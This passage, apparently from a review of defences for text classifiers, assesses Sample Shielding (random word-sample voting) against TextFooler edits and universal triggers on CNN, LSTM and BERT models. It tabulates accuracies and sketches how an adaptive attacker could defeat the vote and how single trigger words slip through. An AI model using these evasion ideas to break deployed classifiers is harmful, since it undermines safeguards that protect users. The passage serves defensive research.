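*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) proposes Sample Shielding, a simpler defence that offers no certificate. It takes random samples of 30% of a text's words and has the classifier vote on them, without retraining. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler in three tests. In the first, the attacker ignores the defence. In the other two, the attacker knows about it and attacks a local copy that includes the vote. The last two columns show accuracy on the resulting edits, first with a fresh set of random samples and then with the attacker's own vote.

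| Dataset and classifier | Attacker ignores defence | Attacker knows, fresh vote | Attacker knows, same vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 69.8 | 88 | 22 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 66.0 | 89 | 11 |
| IMDB, BERT | 74.4 | 80 | 18 |
| AG's News, CNN | 77.3 | 81 | 45 |
| AG's News, LSTM | 60.8 | 78 | 42 |
| AG's News, BERT | 75.5 | 81 | 48 |

Without the defence, accuracy was at most 1.2% for the CNN and LSTM, 1% for BERT on IMDB and 18.7% for BERT on AG's News. The vote helped all three architectures. Oddly, the attacker was less successful when it knew about the defence. This is probably because TextFooler stops as soon as one vote goes wrong. That vote may be wrong because of an unlucky set of samples, so a fresh vote often gives the correct answer.

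An attacker could instead keep editing until the text fails several votes. Rusert and Srinivasan didn't test this, so the figures of 78–89% don't show how well the defence would withstand it. The same-vote figures are too pessimistic because they count every unlucky vote as a successful attack. Accuracy against this more careful attacker probably lies between the two sets of figures.

The accuracy that Sample Shielding loses on unaltered text depends heavily on the task. On IMDB and AG's News, the loss was 1.5 to 6.5 points. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, Sample Shielding cut BERT's accuracy from 92.4% to 76.8% on SST-2 and from 83.5% to 41.4% on MNLI. Texts in SST-2 average nine words, so a 30% sample contains about three. In MNLI, removing words can also destroy the relationship between the two sentences.

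Ye and colleagues, and Rusert and Srinivasan, tested voting against edits to individual texts but not against triggers. A random sample of 30% of a text's words would include all three words of a trigger only 2.7% of the time, but at least one of them 66% of the time. Wallace and colleagues found that one trigger word can do much of the damage, so voting may give only partial protection.
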